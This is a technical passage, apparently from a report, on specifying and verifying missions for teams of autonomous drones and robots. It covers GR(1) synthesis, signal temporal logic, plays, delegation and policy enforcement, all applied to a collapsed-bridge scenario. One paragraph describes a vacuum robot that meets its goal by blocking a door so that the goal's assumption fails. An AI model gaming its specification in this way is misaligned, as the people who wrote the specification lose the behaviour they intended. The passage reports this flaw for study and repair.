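For unrestricted LTL, the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published a much faster algorithm for a restricted form called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1). A GR(1) formula has the shape "assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system". Each side can contain starting conditions, rules for every step, and goals that must come true again and again ("always eventually p"). For one drone at the bridge, it could look like this:

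```
Assume      at the start:     not collapsed
            at every step:    collapsed → next collapsed

Guarantee   at the start:     at_bridge
            at every step:    not north
                              at_bridge → next (at_bridge or on_road)
            again and again:  at_bridge or collapsed
                              at_ford or not collapsed
```

The last two lines make the drone keep returning to the bridge while the bridge stands, and to the ford once the bridge has collapsed. A full version would also list the regions the drone can reach from the road and from the ford.

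### From the formula to the motors

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, showed how to turn such a formula into the movements of a robot. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the map into polygons, and give each one a proposition that is true when the robot is inside it. The river must run along polygon edges, or no set of polygons will match "north".
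2. Write the assumptions and guarantees. Software can generate the rules about which polygons are neighbors.
3. Solve the game. A winning strategy becomes an automaton, a list of states with a next state for each allowed sensor reading.
4. Link each move to a motion controller that drives the robot from any point in one polygon into the next without entering a third.
5. Run the automaton. The robot reads its sensors, finds the next state and activates the matching motion controller.

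In their first example, a robot searches four of 12 regions for a character called Nemo. When it finds him, it stops and turns on its camera. If he disappears, it resumes the search. The researchers specified this behavior without programming a route.

A larger example had a robot herd dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions under ten rules. In the first version, the rules contradicted each other if a dog and a cat appeared together. One rule required the robot to start herding the dog, another required it to start herding the cat, and a third prohibited herding both at once. The algorithm produced no controller until the researchers changed the rule about cats. This is a strength of synthesis, since an operator would much rather learn about a contradiction before launch than during the mission.

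In a team, each robot can treat the others as part of its environment. In a two-robot version of the search, the first robot transmits Nemo's location and the second goes there. The second robot must stay put until it receives a location, so if the radio didn't work, it would wait forever and still satisfy its formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also exclude tasks that require joint timing, such as two robots entering a room at the same moment.

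### How quickly the problem grows

Each additional yes-or-no proposition can double the number of situations in the game. The Nemo example has 14 propositions (12 regions, a camera and a sensor), which gives 2¹⁴ or 16,384 combinations. But the robot can be in only one region at a time, so at most 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 of them are possible. A team has no such luck, because the vehicles' positions multiply:

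| Vehicles on a 12-region map | Other yes-or-no propositions | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 2 | 6,912 |
| 3 | 5 | 55,296 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,769,472 |

According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, synthesis time grows with the cube of the number of states. One more proposition could double the number of states, making synthesis take eight times as long. On a desktop computer in 2009, they could generate an automaton with a few hundred states in seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour.

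Newer tools process whole sets of states at once, so the number of propositions is a less reliable guide. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of encoding the same robot capabilities. Synthesis was usually faster with the encoding that used fewer propositions, but the resulting controllers weren't reliably smaller.

*Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Laura Humphrey of the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory and two university researchers, uses a model checker to plan surveillance missions for several drones. The researchers give the model checker the claim that no plan can satisfy the mission, and the counterexample it returns is a plan that does.

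One test had four drones arrive at the same point together from different directions, with rules to keep certain pairs apart on the way. On a five-by-five grid, one algorithm took 0.55 seconds with two such rules, 51 seconds with three and 492 seconds with four. Another algorithm took less than 0.3 seconds each time, but it was the slower one without the separation rules. The longest run, about eight minutes, would use up a sixth of the time left at the bridge. Humphrey and colleagues report that operators won't accept slow planning or poor plans.

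These plans were fixed routes. Unlike a controller derived from a game, they didn't have to cover every possible surprise, so they are an easier case than the one at the bridge.

### What the proof covers

Engineers call a synthesized controller "correct by construction", meaning that it satisfies its formula under three conditions, each of which can fail: the assumptions hold, the propositions match the world, and the software tools work properly.

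If the environment breaks an assumption about its possible moves, the controller usually has no next step, and execution stops with an error. In the Nemo example, this would happen if the robot detected Nemo in a region where the formula rules that out, or if someone picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere. A ground robot can often stop safely, but a drone needs another program to take over.

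Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume perfect sensors. If the drone's camera software mistakes a shadow for a gap in the bridge, "collapsed" becomes true and the drone leaves an intact bridge unwatched. This may produce no error message, because the drone's behavior still matches the formula at every step.

The robot can also break an assumption itself. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a robot that makes its assumptions false no longer has to meet the corresponding goals. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) illustrates this with a vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. It can satisfy this requirement by standing next to a door forever so that the door can't open. The ground robot at the bridge could do the same by parking across the road that the formula assumes will clear. Earlier researchers developed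 a version of synthesis that rules out this behavior, and the 2026 paper adds strategies that adapt while the robot runs.

Even without such a trick, a controller can satisfy a formula and still fail to get the robot to its goal. Conner and colleagues found that some ways of specifying how a controller retries failed actions produced controllers that met the formula but could enter a loop from which the robot could never reach its goal. They built a tool that searches each controller for such loops and for dead ends before it goes onto a robot, and flew a quadcopter with controllers from their system. They recommend checking every controller, which is sensible because proving that a controller satisfies its formula evidently doesn't rule out these faults.

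Finally, the formula may be wrong. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an order to visit a kitchen and then an office. An expert might write "eventually (kitchen and eventually office)", but a robot can satisfy this by visiting the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. Preventing this also requires "(not office) until kitchen". Specialists make similar mistakes in print. In an example by Tumova and colleagues, a robot must avoid an epoxy floor, but the formula has "not always epoxy" where it needs "always not epoxy". The printed formula only requires the robot to be off the floor once.

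### An escort mission

Humphrey later used GR(1) synthesis for a simulated escort mission, described with Hamil and Huguet in *End-to-End Verification of Initial and Transition Properties of GR(1) Designs in SPARK*. Two surveillance drones accompany a "VIP" drone among five regions while an enemy drone moves around. The VIP may enter only regions that a surveillance drone has already visited. It may change regions only with an escort, must never share a region with the enemy, and must keep returning to regions 1 and 5. The tool Salty produced a controller with 97 states, and other software turned the controller's outputs into flight commands for the simulator.

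The guarantee depends on the formula's assumptions that the enemy never enters region 1 or 2 and never stays forever in any of the other three. These assumptions are useful because they specify when the mission can succeed, but a real enemy may violate them.

The formula also contained an error. To limit the enemy's movement, the researchers had written "always not in region 1" when they needed "always next not in region 1". This allowed the enemy to enter region 1 but left it with no legal move afterward. The algorithm therefore had no reason to plan further, and 34 of the 97 states had no next state. Simulating the controller in Python had not revealed the mistake. The researchers found it only when Salty generated the controller in SPARK, a programming language with stricter checks, and the code failed to compile.

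The researchers then tried to verify controllers for 40 specifications in SPARK. Most controllers with fewer than 4,000 transitions between states passed completely, but verification ran out of memory on seven larger ones. The verification covered the starting conditions and the rules for every step, but not the goals that must be met repeatedly. It could therefore confirm that the VIP never meets the enemy, but not that the VIP ever reaches region 5.

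### A correct controller at a missing bridge

Suppose the engineers encode only the task and the prohibition from the bridge order:

```
Guarantee   at every step:    not north
            again and again:  at_bridge
```

The resulting controller keeps the drone at the bridge and south of the river. When the bridge collapses, neither line becomes false, so the proof remains valid and the drone continues filming, as the BDI agent did without its `find_crossing` plan.

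The earlier version sends the drone to the ford only because the engineers foresaw a collapse and wrote two lines about it. This is little better than the decision matrix that Tolk and colleagues proposed for BML. A more ambitious approach is to make the convoy's crossing the goal. The team can't drive the trucks, however, so the environment would win the game simply by leaving the convoy parked. The engineers also have to specify how the team's actions help:

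```
Define      way_open = (at_bridge and not collapsed)
                       or (at_ford and convoy_warned)

Assume      at every step:    convoy_across → next convoy_across
            again and again:  convoy_across or not way_open

Guarantee   again and again:  convoy_across
```

The second assumption means that the convoy won't wait forever if the team keeps a way open. If the formula also includes rules for how the vehicles move and how they can warn the convoy, the algorithm can work out what the team should do without an explicit rule for going to the ford after a collapse. The team should watch the bridge while it stands, then move to the ford and warn the convoy.

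This is as close as synthesis comes to following a purpose, and it improves on watching the rubble. But the difficult part is now in the assumption, because somebody had to know before the mission that the ford was a possible crossing and that a warning would be enough for the convoy to use it. If the water is too deep for the trucks, the proof does not cover what happens to them.

### Helping people write the formula

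Few operators can write LTL, and the kitchen example suggests that experts need help too. One remedy is a catalog of patterns with tested formulas. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns, such as patrolling a set of places, visiting them in a strict order, or reacting immediately to an event. "Stay south of the river" is an instance of their global avoidance pattern.

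They then tested the catalog on 1,251 formulas from earlier tools and papers and could express 1,154 of them, or 92 percent. They also produced plans for five scenarios developed with two robotics companies, and real robots carried out the plans correctly. The coverage test measured whether the patterns could reproduce formulas that specialists had already written. It didn't measure whether those formulas matched what anyone wanted, and most of the written requirements the researchers examined were ambiguous.

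People can fill in the patterns using structured English, a small set of fixed sentence forms that software translates into logic. Menghi and colleagues built PsALM to do this. An earlier tool, LTLMoP, turns structured English into a working robot controller. With such a tool, the operator could enter a sentence such as "if you are sensing collapse, visit the ford". *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* adapts the approach to spacecraft and uses FRET, a NASA tool with its own structured English. Language models can now also draft formulas from ordinary sentences.

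When no controller exists, the operator needs to know why. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports a case study in which engineers used counter-strategies to find out. A counter-strategy is a way for the environment to defeat every possible controller. For the strict deadline at the bridge, the counter-strategy would be that the bridge stands until 05:59 and then falls. An operator could understand that without reading logic, and could then decide whether to relax the deadline or accept the assumption.

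### Repairing a broken assumption

Some researchers want the robot to revise its own formula when an assumption fails. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, give the example of a robot that must drive from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle. The formula assumes that an obstacle on a nearby walkway won't move, but the obstacle moves into the aisle. A monitor detects the violation, and the software weakens the assumption to allow what happened. It then checks whether any controller can still satisfy the formula. If none can, it searches for a new skill that would make the task possible again, in this case driving along the walkway. The researchers demonstrated the approach on a real robot in a factory-like setting.

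At the bridge, the outcome would depend on the goal. If the formula assumes that the bridge will stand, the monitor would detect the collapse and weaken that assumption. If the goal is to keep watching the bridge, a controller still exists, so the software would not attempt a repair. If the goal is for the convoy to cross and the formula mentions only the bridge, no controller exists, and the software would search for a new skill. It could find the ford only if somebody had included it in the map and in the description of how convoys cross rivers.

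*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) addresses the same problem and describes an earlier method that first weakens the assumptions to fit what happened, then looks for revised guarantees that a controller can still meet. A military team would need to restrict this method, because weakening a guarantee changes the mission. The operator might accept a later deadline but not a looser ban on going north, and the software can't distinguish the two unless someone has marked which guarantees are negotiable.

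### Ranked rules and near misses

If a team can't satisfy every rule, it can look for the plan that violates them least. Tumova and colleagues trace this approach to work from 2013 that measured and minimized the level of violation. In a version with ranked rules, the planner compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next one only to break ties.

Suppose the bridge has collapsed and one drone has 45 minutes left. It can stay, move to the ford, or hover over the north bank, where it can see both sites. The figures are the minutes for which each plan breaks each rule:

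| Plan | Rule 1: stay south | Rule 2: keep the ford in view | Rule 3: keep the bridge in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the bridge | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Move to the ford | 0 | 3 | 45 |
| Hover over the north bank | 42 | 3 | 3 |

The ranking eliminates the north bank first and then selects the ford. A planner that only added up the minutes would stay at the bridge, which totals 45 minutes, against 48 for each of the others. So the result depends on the ranking. Somebody has to provide that ranking, and the drone crews in Schneider's study changed theirs considerably within a single mission.

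Signal temporal logic (STL) measures violations in a different way. It replaces true-or-false propositions with measured quantities and attaches time limits to the operators. With time in minutes and distance in meters, the drone's orders after the collapse could be:

```
always[0,45]      (distance south of the river ≥ 0)
eventually[0,10]  (distance to the ford ≤ 100)
```

This sets a deadline for the ford, which "eventually" in LTL could not do. STL also has a score called robustness, which is positive if the drone satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For "always", the score is the lowest value during the period, and for "eventually" it is the highest. If two formulas must both hold, their combined score is the lower of the two.

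A drone that never comes closer than 30 meters to the river scores 30 on the first line. If it gets within 80 meters of the ford in the first ten minutes, it scores 20 on the second, so its overall score is 20, the lower of the two. If a gust carries it 5 meters over the river, its overall score drops to −5. A planner can search for the route with the highest score, which leaves some margin for gusts. One method finds the best possible route for suitable problems but slows down as missions get longer. A faster method uses smooth approximations and may return a route that is only better than similar ones.

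Taking the lowest score causes trouble when the quantities have different scales. Suppose the team also has to find a place where the water is at most 0.7 meters deep, and the shallowest it finds is 0.5 meters deep. That line scores 0.2, and so does the whole mission. Keeping the drone 30 meters from the river instead of one then doesn't raise the mission's score. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but someone has to decide how many meters from the river should count as much as 10 centimeters of water depth, and the operator's order doesn't indicate that.

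## Plays, delegated tasks and machine-checked policies

Most operators know how to hand a job to a subordinate and set limits on how to do it. Researchers have copied this in three ways. An operator can call a play, which is a named template for a group activity, and fill in as much of it as they like. A person or a vehicle can delegate a task to another vehicle, which accepts only if it can show that the task is feasible. Software can also check each action against policies, which are rules that permit, forbid or require actions.

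### Calling a play

A coach who calls a play by name doesn't have to explain where each player should run, because the team has practiced it. Christopher Miller, a researcher at the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman built an interface called Playbook on this idea. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), they argue that a supervisor and subordinates need to share a hierarchical model of their tasks so that the supervisor can delegate at any level.

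Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. Its three plays were interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of air defenses. An operator who chose airfield denial had to specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The task model already contained the outline of the mission, which was to fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps after suppressing the air defenses. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to a planning program, or open a subtask and set details such as a dispersed approach. Five selections could produce a complete plan for several aircraft. The planner reported when no plan could meet the instructions, for example because the target was beyond the aircraft's range.

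Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each with its own duty for the subordinate:

| Instruction | Subordinate's duty | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | A usable crossing is under watch |
| Plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Film the bridge until 06:00 |
| Ban | Avoid the state or action, or report that it can't | Stay south of the river |
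| Stipulation | Include the state or action, or report that it can't | Use both drones |
| Value statement | Aim for the most valuable outcome | Intact trucks matter more than punctual ones |

A drone given only a plan can follow it by filming the rubble, while one given a goal has to look for another crossing. But Miller's prototype accepted only plans and stipulations. Miller expected bans to be fairly easy to add, but expected goals to require changes to the task model, which recorded actions and only implied what they would achieve.

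A play for the bridge might look like this:

```
Play         Watch crossing
Site         Bridge1                       set by the operator
For          Convoy1, until 06:00          set by the operator
Vehicles     Drone1, Drone2, Robot1        set by the operator
Area         south of the river            set by the operator
Positions    any with a clear view         left to the planner
Site lost    look for another crossing     part of the template
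```

The last line sends the drones to find the ford. As with the decision matrix that Tolk and colleagues proposed, someone still had to foresee that a crossing could fail, but only once for all the missions that use the play. Miller also wanted the planner to monitor events during a mission and report when the current plan was unlikely to accomplish what the user wanted. That would provide the second of the four abilities, judging whether the plan still serves its purpose. But a report is little help if the radio is dead and the template doesn't specify what to do next.

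### From eight robots to more than a hundred

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple form of Playbook in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005). They used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, in which participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

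In one experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defense, and participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished faster. In another, participants did best when they could combine plays with manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The last experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces were better with four robots but had no advantage with eight.

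So being able to choose the level of detail helps only if the operator has time to do it. The results also depend on a person watching the game and changing the play when the opponent changes posture. They are good evidence for plays as a way to give orders, but they don't show what robots do when a play stops making sense and nobody can call a new one.

A later U.S. military project, IMPACT, gave one operator a set of plays for defending a simulated base with a dozen air, ground and surface vehicles. The operator chose a play and a place, and software proposed which vehicles to send and by what route. Operators performed better with IMPACT than with a simpler baseline system. In a related experiment, Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) had a software agent recommend two plans for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because it lacked outside information,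 such as the commander's intent. Operators caught more of these errors when the display also showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and their workload did not increase. A vehicle out of radio contact also lacks this outside information, and it has no operator to correct its errors.

Allied researchers combined IMPACT with their own software and used the result, Allied IMPACT, to direct real and simulated vehicles at the Autonomous Warrior exercise in Jervis Bay, Australia, in November 2018. They were mostly testing whether several countries' systems could work together under one set of plays.

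DARPA's OFFSET program applied the idea to swarms, with the goal of having up to 250 small air and ground robots help infantry in cities. It paid teams to write swarm tactics, such as surrounding or searching a building. An operator assigned a tactic to a group, and software chose the robots and their routes. In the last of six field experiments, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator directed more than 100 real robots. Researchers who estimated the operator's workload from body sensors found only short periods of overload.

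RoboFlag participants lost the benefit of flexible control at eight robots. An OFFSET operator could manage a hundred, probably because the operator mostly dealt with groups and rarely with individual robots. However, very few people served as swarm commanders, and they knew their system well, so an ordinary platoon leader might manage fewer. The U.S. Air Force has since tried plays for weapons that coordinate with one another in flight.

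### Accepting a task only if it is feasible

A play assumes that the vehicles can do what it contains. Doherty, Landén and Heintz, in *A Distributed Task Specification Language for Mixed-Initiative Delegation*, make a vehicle check this before it accepts a job. The researchers, at Linköping University in Sweden, write a request as

```
Delegate(A, B, task, constraints)
```

A is the person or vehicle that hands over the task, and B is the one that receives it. The task consists of a goal and possibly a plan. Before the request, A must have the goal, believe that B can do the task, and depend on B for it. If B accepts, B adopts the goal, commits to the plan, and must be able to carry it out. Both then know that they have a contract.

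The more actions and constraints A specifies in the request, the less freedom B has. If A gives a goal with no plan and few constraints, B has to work out the method itself. This is a simple form of adjustable autonomy, which means changing, during a mission, how much a system may decide without asking a person.

The bridge order could become:

```
Delegate(Operator, Drone1,
  task:         goal "a usable crossing for Convoy1 is under watch"
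                plan none
  constraints:  from now until 06:00;
                all team vehicles stay south of the river)
```

To decide whether it can accept, Drone1 breaks the goal into a tree of smaller tasks. For each one, it either shows that it can do the task itself or delegates it to another vehicle, which makes the same check. The process ends at elementary actions. For a flight, Doherty and colleagues require values that satisfy

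```
arrival = start + distance / speed
minimum speed ≤ speed ≤ maximum speed
```

together with every time limit higher up the tree. If all the conditions can hold at once, the team can accept. If they can't, the software tries giving the tasks to different vehicles, because a conflict under one assignment doesn't prove that the mission is impossible.

Suppose the bridge has collapsed. It is 05:15, and Drone1 needs a vehicle at the ford by 05:45. A drone could be there at about 05:18, but the ground robot would not arrive until 05:51, so the robot has to refuse the task. Drone1 therefore delegates the ford to Drone2 and keeps the task of finding the operator.

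This works because the operator delegated a goal and not just a plan to film the bridge. But Doherty and colleagues note that, depending on how much autonomy B has, A may have to agree that B's chosen plan is viable. At 05:15 the operator can't agree to anything, so the original request has to include permission to proceed without that agreement.

A vehicle can also delegate a task to a person, such as judging whether the ford would hold a ten-ton truck. Without a human judgment or a constraint on water depth, the check shows only that a drone can reach the ford, not whether the convoy can cross it.

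The Linköping team ran a prototype in simulation and on Yamaha RMAX helicopters in the field. Because the software separates the mission's description from its execution, it can return to assigning tasks after a failure.

### Checking every action against a policy

Delegation sets limits for one task, but some limits should hold for every task. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Andrzej Uszok and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida developed KAoS, a framework for such policies. A positive authorization permits an action and a negative one forbids it. A positive obligation requires an action, and a negative one waives a requirement. Each policy describes who it applies to, what kind of action it covers and under what circumstances. In simplified form, three policies for the bridge could be:

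| Policy | Type | Rule | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Negative authorization | No team vehicle may enter the north bank | High |
| P2 | Positive obligation | A vehicle that finds a crossing unusable must report it to the operator and the convoy | Medium |
| P3 | Positive authorization | While the operator is out of contact, drones may search within 5 km of the bridge | Low |

P1 and P3 conflict because part of the circle around the bridge lies north of the river. KAoS can detect this when someone enters the policies, before any vehicle moves. It looks for pairs of policies that cover some of the same actions, where one permits or requires what the other forbids, or one requires what the other waives. The policy with the higher priority takes precedence, and the software can narrow the other to remove the overlap. Here it would limit P3 to the part of the circle south of the river,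 which still includes the ford.

During the mission, the check takes four steps:

1. The drone's planner proposes an action, such as flying to a point 200 meters north of the river.
2. A program called an enforcer intercepts the proposal before it reaches the flight controls.
3. A local guard program compares the actor, the action and the place with its stored policies.
4. The guard finds that P1 forbids the flight, and the enforcer blocks it.

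The guard keeps its own copy of the policies, so it can keep checking actions after the radio fails, although it can't receive new policies. The check works for any planner, including one that nobody has analyzed. But it covers only actions that a program proposes, so it can't stop a gust from carrying the drone across the river. A wrong position reading can also cause the guard to approve a forbidden flight.

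Obligations are harder to enforce. An enforcer can stop a flight, but it can't create a radio link, so P2 may go unmet however well the software works. Someone must also decide whether to permit actions that no policy mentions. If they are forbidden by default, a drone may not flash its lights to stop the convoy short of the bridge unless someone has already written a policy that allows it.

### Changing the limits during a mission

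Researchers disagree about who should adjust a system's autonomy. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, reserve the term adjustable autonomy for changes a person makes during the mission, such as calling a play. In what they call an adaptive system, software takes over functions when it detects an emergency or an overloaded operator, under rules the operator has accepted in advance. They also describe a missile defense arrangement that combines the two, in which an operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the automation fires by itself.

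Bradshaw's group argued that autonomy can be adjusted by separately changing what a system is allowed to do, what it is required to do, what it is capable of, and what its circumstances make possible. For the drone at the bridge, these changes might be permission to leave its post, release from the duty to ask first, a sensor that measures water depth, and clear airspace along the river. Permission to judge the ford is of little use to a drone without a depth sensor. Another program, Kaa, used decision theory to choose among such changes instead of leaving the choice to a person.

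When the drones lose radio contact, no one can adjust their limits by hand, so the onboard rules must already include the adjustment. P3 gives the drones more freedom in that case, which is reasonable for a search with cameras. A designer can also tighten the limits, as U.S. rules do by barring weapons that lose their link from picking new targets.

Coactive design, a method developed by Matthew Johnson, starts from how people and machines depend on each other and treats autonomy as secondary. Designers using it check whether teammates can see what the others are doing, predict what they will do next, and direct them. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, Zach (2016), a Marine captain, applied it to a planned Marine Corps team of people, aircraft and ground robots. Zach broke each task into the abilities it needs and examined which team members could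 provide or support each one, which reveals where the team has an alternative if one member fails. The project produced a list of design requirements, so it did not show whether the method produces a better team.

At the bridge, the operator can no longer see or direct the vehicles after 05:10 and can only predict what they will do. An operator who knows that the play includes a search for another crossing can guess that a drone may be at the ford, and can send someone there or warn the convoy by another route. A cleverer team that improvised freely might find a better solution, but the operator would have no idea where to look.

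### Orders that a program can check for contradictions

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School wanted a method that let human commanders approve a robot's entire mission, including its ethical limits, before launch. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes their method, the Mission Execution Ontology. An analyst writes the mission in a structured language that people and machines can both read, tests it for logical contradictions, and runs it in simulation. The analyst repeats these steps until the orders are ready.

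A mission consists of goals, and each goal can end in success, failure or an exception. Exceptions include actual or imminent violations of a constraint, such as coming too close to a ship. For each outcome, the orders specify which goal comes next. Because the constraints are separate from the goals, a vehicle can respond differently when it is about to violate a constraint than when it has failed to find its target.

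The tests for contradictions use description logic, a family of logics for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Its designers restricted what it can express so that programs can check it reliably. One rule is:

```
Mission ⊑ ∀startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1 startsWith.Goal
```

One rule requires every mission to start with exactly one goal and nothing else. If an analyst gives a mission two different starting goals, the software reports a contradiction. Other rules require a mission to include at least one goal and allow only constraints to constrain it.

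Two of the most useful rules are that a vehicle should receive a mission only if it can detect every constraint in it, and only if it can accomplish every goal. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) lists both as impossible to express in description logic. Other software can make these checks, but a mission that passes the logical test alone may still be unsuitable for the vehicle. For example, "stay south of the river" is a coherent constraint even for a drone that can't tell when it crosses the river because its satellite navigation is jammed.

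Brutzman and colleagues worked through four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty:

| Scenario | The vehicle's job | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find the sailor and stay close until rescue | Take direct control if the vehicle gets in the way |
| Drifting lifeboat | Track it beyond the horizon and relay messages | Give instructions in advance for a lost link |
| Pirate attack | Find the pirates, warn them, and defend a merchant ship | Confirm who is who and authorize lethal force |
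| Hospital ship decoy | Respond to a warship's signals coming from a hospital ship | Confirm who is who and authorize lethal force |

In the hospital ship scenario, an enemy has made the ship give off the electronic signature of a warship. Vehicles that respond reflexively to the signal attack the ship, which is a war crime. Under the other set of orders, the vehicles must check the ship's identity and get a person's permission before using force. They don't get permission, so they report the threat and search for whoever is behind the deception.

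The comparison makes clear why a permission step matters, but the researchers wrote both sets of decisions, which determined the outcomes. It doesn't measure how often a real vehicle, or a real officer with the same misleading signal on a screen, would identify the ship correctly. Work on the missions was also incomplete, since the researchers still called for demonstrations of the method, including the ethical checks, on all of them. They also found some of their vocabulary awkward. Of its 12 goal types, the closest to scanning for vessels was collecting environmental samples.

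None of the 12 types describes a purpose, so the test for contradictions can't detect that an order has become pointless.

### Many permitted actions, one useful one

At 05:15, with the bridge down and the report sent, the team could send one drone to the ford and the other to find the operator without breaking P1, P2 or P3. It could also send both drones to search the bank to the west, where there is no ford, or leave both over the rubble until six. The policies rule out the flight over the north bank but don't restrict the choice among these three options. More obligations would narrow the choice, but each would cover only a case that someone foresaw.

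Defenders of limits can reply that commanders can verify only limited freedom. Brutzman's practical test is whether an officer can read a mission and say that they understand and approve it, or that their own team could carry it out. If not, the order probably needs more work. A commander can also accept responsibility much more easily for a team that will never cross the river than for one that will do whatever it thinks best. Shattuck's company commanders matched their superior's intent only about a third of the time, so assuming that a machine will do better without limits would be rash.

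In the 1990s, the Naval Postgraduate School's robot submarine Phoenix chose its actions by logical inference from a set of rules. It performed well at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove that kind of mission control correct. Its successor, the Aries, followed fixed steps, each with a limited number of outcomes, so the researchers could check every possible sequence. A mission with eight goals, three outcomes each and no loops has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences, which a computer can check quickly. The pirate scenario needed loops, so Brutzman and colleagues require each loop to have a condition that ends it, such as a deadline or a maximum number of repetitions.

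The reply is convincing about harm the vehicles might cause, but much weaker about harm they might fail to prevent. A commander who verifies only the limits confirms that the team won't do certain bad things, but learns little about whether it will be useful.

Miller's value statements could help choose among the plans that the limits allow. Each assigns a positive or negative value to a condition, and software adds up the values for the expected result of each plan. Miller and colleagues used them to divide scarce radio capacity on a battlefield according to the commander's priorities. At the bridge, a high value for warning the convoy and a lower one for watching the ford would favor the useful plan over the other two. But values are harder to check than bans. An officer can check a ban by reading one line and looking at a map, but would have to try a set of values on dozens of invented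 emergencies to see what it leads to, and the real emergency might still be different.

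## Uncrewed aircraft that continue a mission when communications fail

Most uncrewed aircraft stop the mission and return home when they lose their radio link, a much simpler rule than any set of values or policies. The operator loads this lost-link procedure before takeoff. If no valid signal arrives for a set time, the aircraft climbs, flies to a preset point and circles there. If the link still doesn't return, it follows a preset route home and lands.

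Climbing helps because hills and the curve of the earth block many radio links. Over flat ground, an antenna at ground level can reach an aircraft *h* meters up from as far as roughly 4.1 × √*h* kilometers away. Climbing from 100 to 400 meters doubles the radio range from about 41 to 82 km. Climbing does little against a jammer, which also gets a clearer line to the aircraft.

The procedure exists for safety, because air traffic controllers need to know where an aircraft that nobody is controlling will go so they can keep others away from it. But it treats lost contact as a fault, and in a war the enemy may have caused it. An enemy who knows the procedure can end a reconnaissance flight by switching on a jammer. According to DARPA (2019), aircraft that lost contact would revert to their last programmed mission. This keeps them working, but they can't adapt to anything that happens afterward.

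Returning home from the bridge could even be useful by chance, if the drone left after the collapse and brought the operator a recording of it. A drone that left a minute before the collapse would bring back only pictures of the intact bridge.

### Dividing the work without an operator

Collaborative autonomy is software that lets a group of vehicles work together under one person's supervision and keep cooperating when they lose contact with that person. Each vehicle stores a copy of the team's picture of the situation, with the time of every observation, and sends changes to the others when it can, so the copies diverge whenever a link drops.

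The vehicles can divide up jobs by bidding. Suppose the bridge has collapsed and all three vehicles can still talk to one another. Drone1 is at the ford, Drone2 is 2 km south of the bridge and the robot is beside the bridge. The operator is 6 km south of the bridge. Each vehicle bids the number of seconds it needs to reach a job, and the lowest bid wins:

| Job | Drone1 | Drone2 | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
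| Watch the ford | **0** | 240 | 2,160 |
| Find the operator | 447 | **267** | 4,320 |
| Stay at the bridge | 200 | 133 | **0** |

If one vehicle collected the bids and announced the winners, the others could not be assigned jobs if it dropped out. In a consensus method, every vehicle keeps a list of the best bid it has received for each job and passes the list to its neighbors. A vehicle gives up a job when it receives a better bid. In 2009, Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published a well-known version called the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which vehicles bid on several jobs at once. They proved that a connected team settles on an assignment without conflicts. If a job never becomes more valuable because a vehicle already has others, the total value of the assignment is at least half of the best possible.

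Bidding determines which vehicle does a task, but something else has to add a task such as "watch the ford" to the list. That could be a play, a planner or a response the operator authorized before the mission. The team also needs rules for rejoining that specify how vehicles merge their pictures of the situation, when they bid again and how the operator takes back control.

### A drone with old news

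Suppose Drone2 flies behind a hill at 05:10 and loses contact with the operator and the other vehicles. Its last picture, from 05:09, shows the bridge standing. Under a team rule, a drone that receives no messages for five minutes goes to find the operator.

| Time | Drone1 | Drone2 |
|---|---|---|
| 05:12 | Films the collapse | Still has the picture from 05:09 |
| 05:15 | Searches the south bank | Leaves to find the operator |
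| 05:16 | Finds the ford | On its way |
| 05:19 | Depends on its software | Tells the operator that the bridge is standing |

This is worse than no report, because an operator who had heard nothing might have held the convoy back. The report would do less harm if it included the time of the observation, as in "standing at 05:09".

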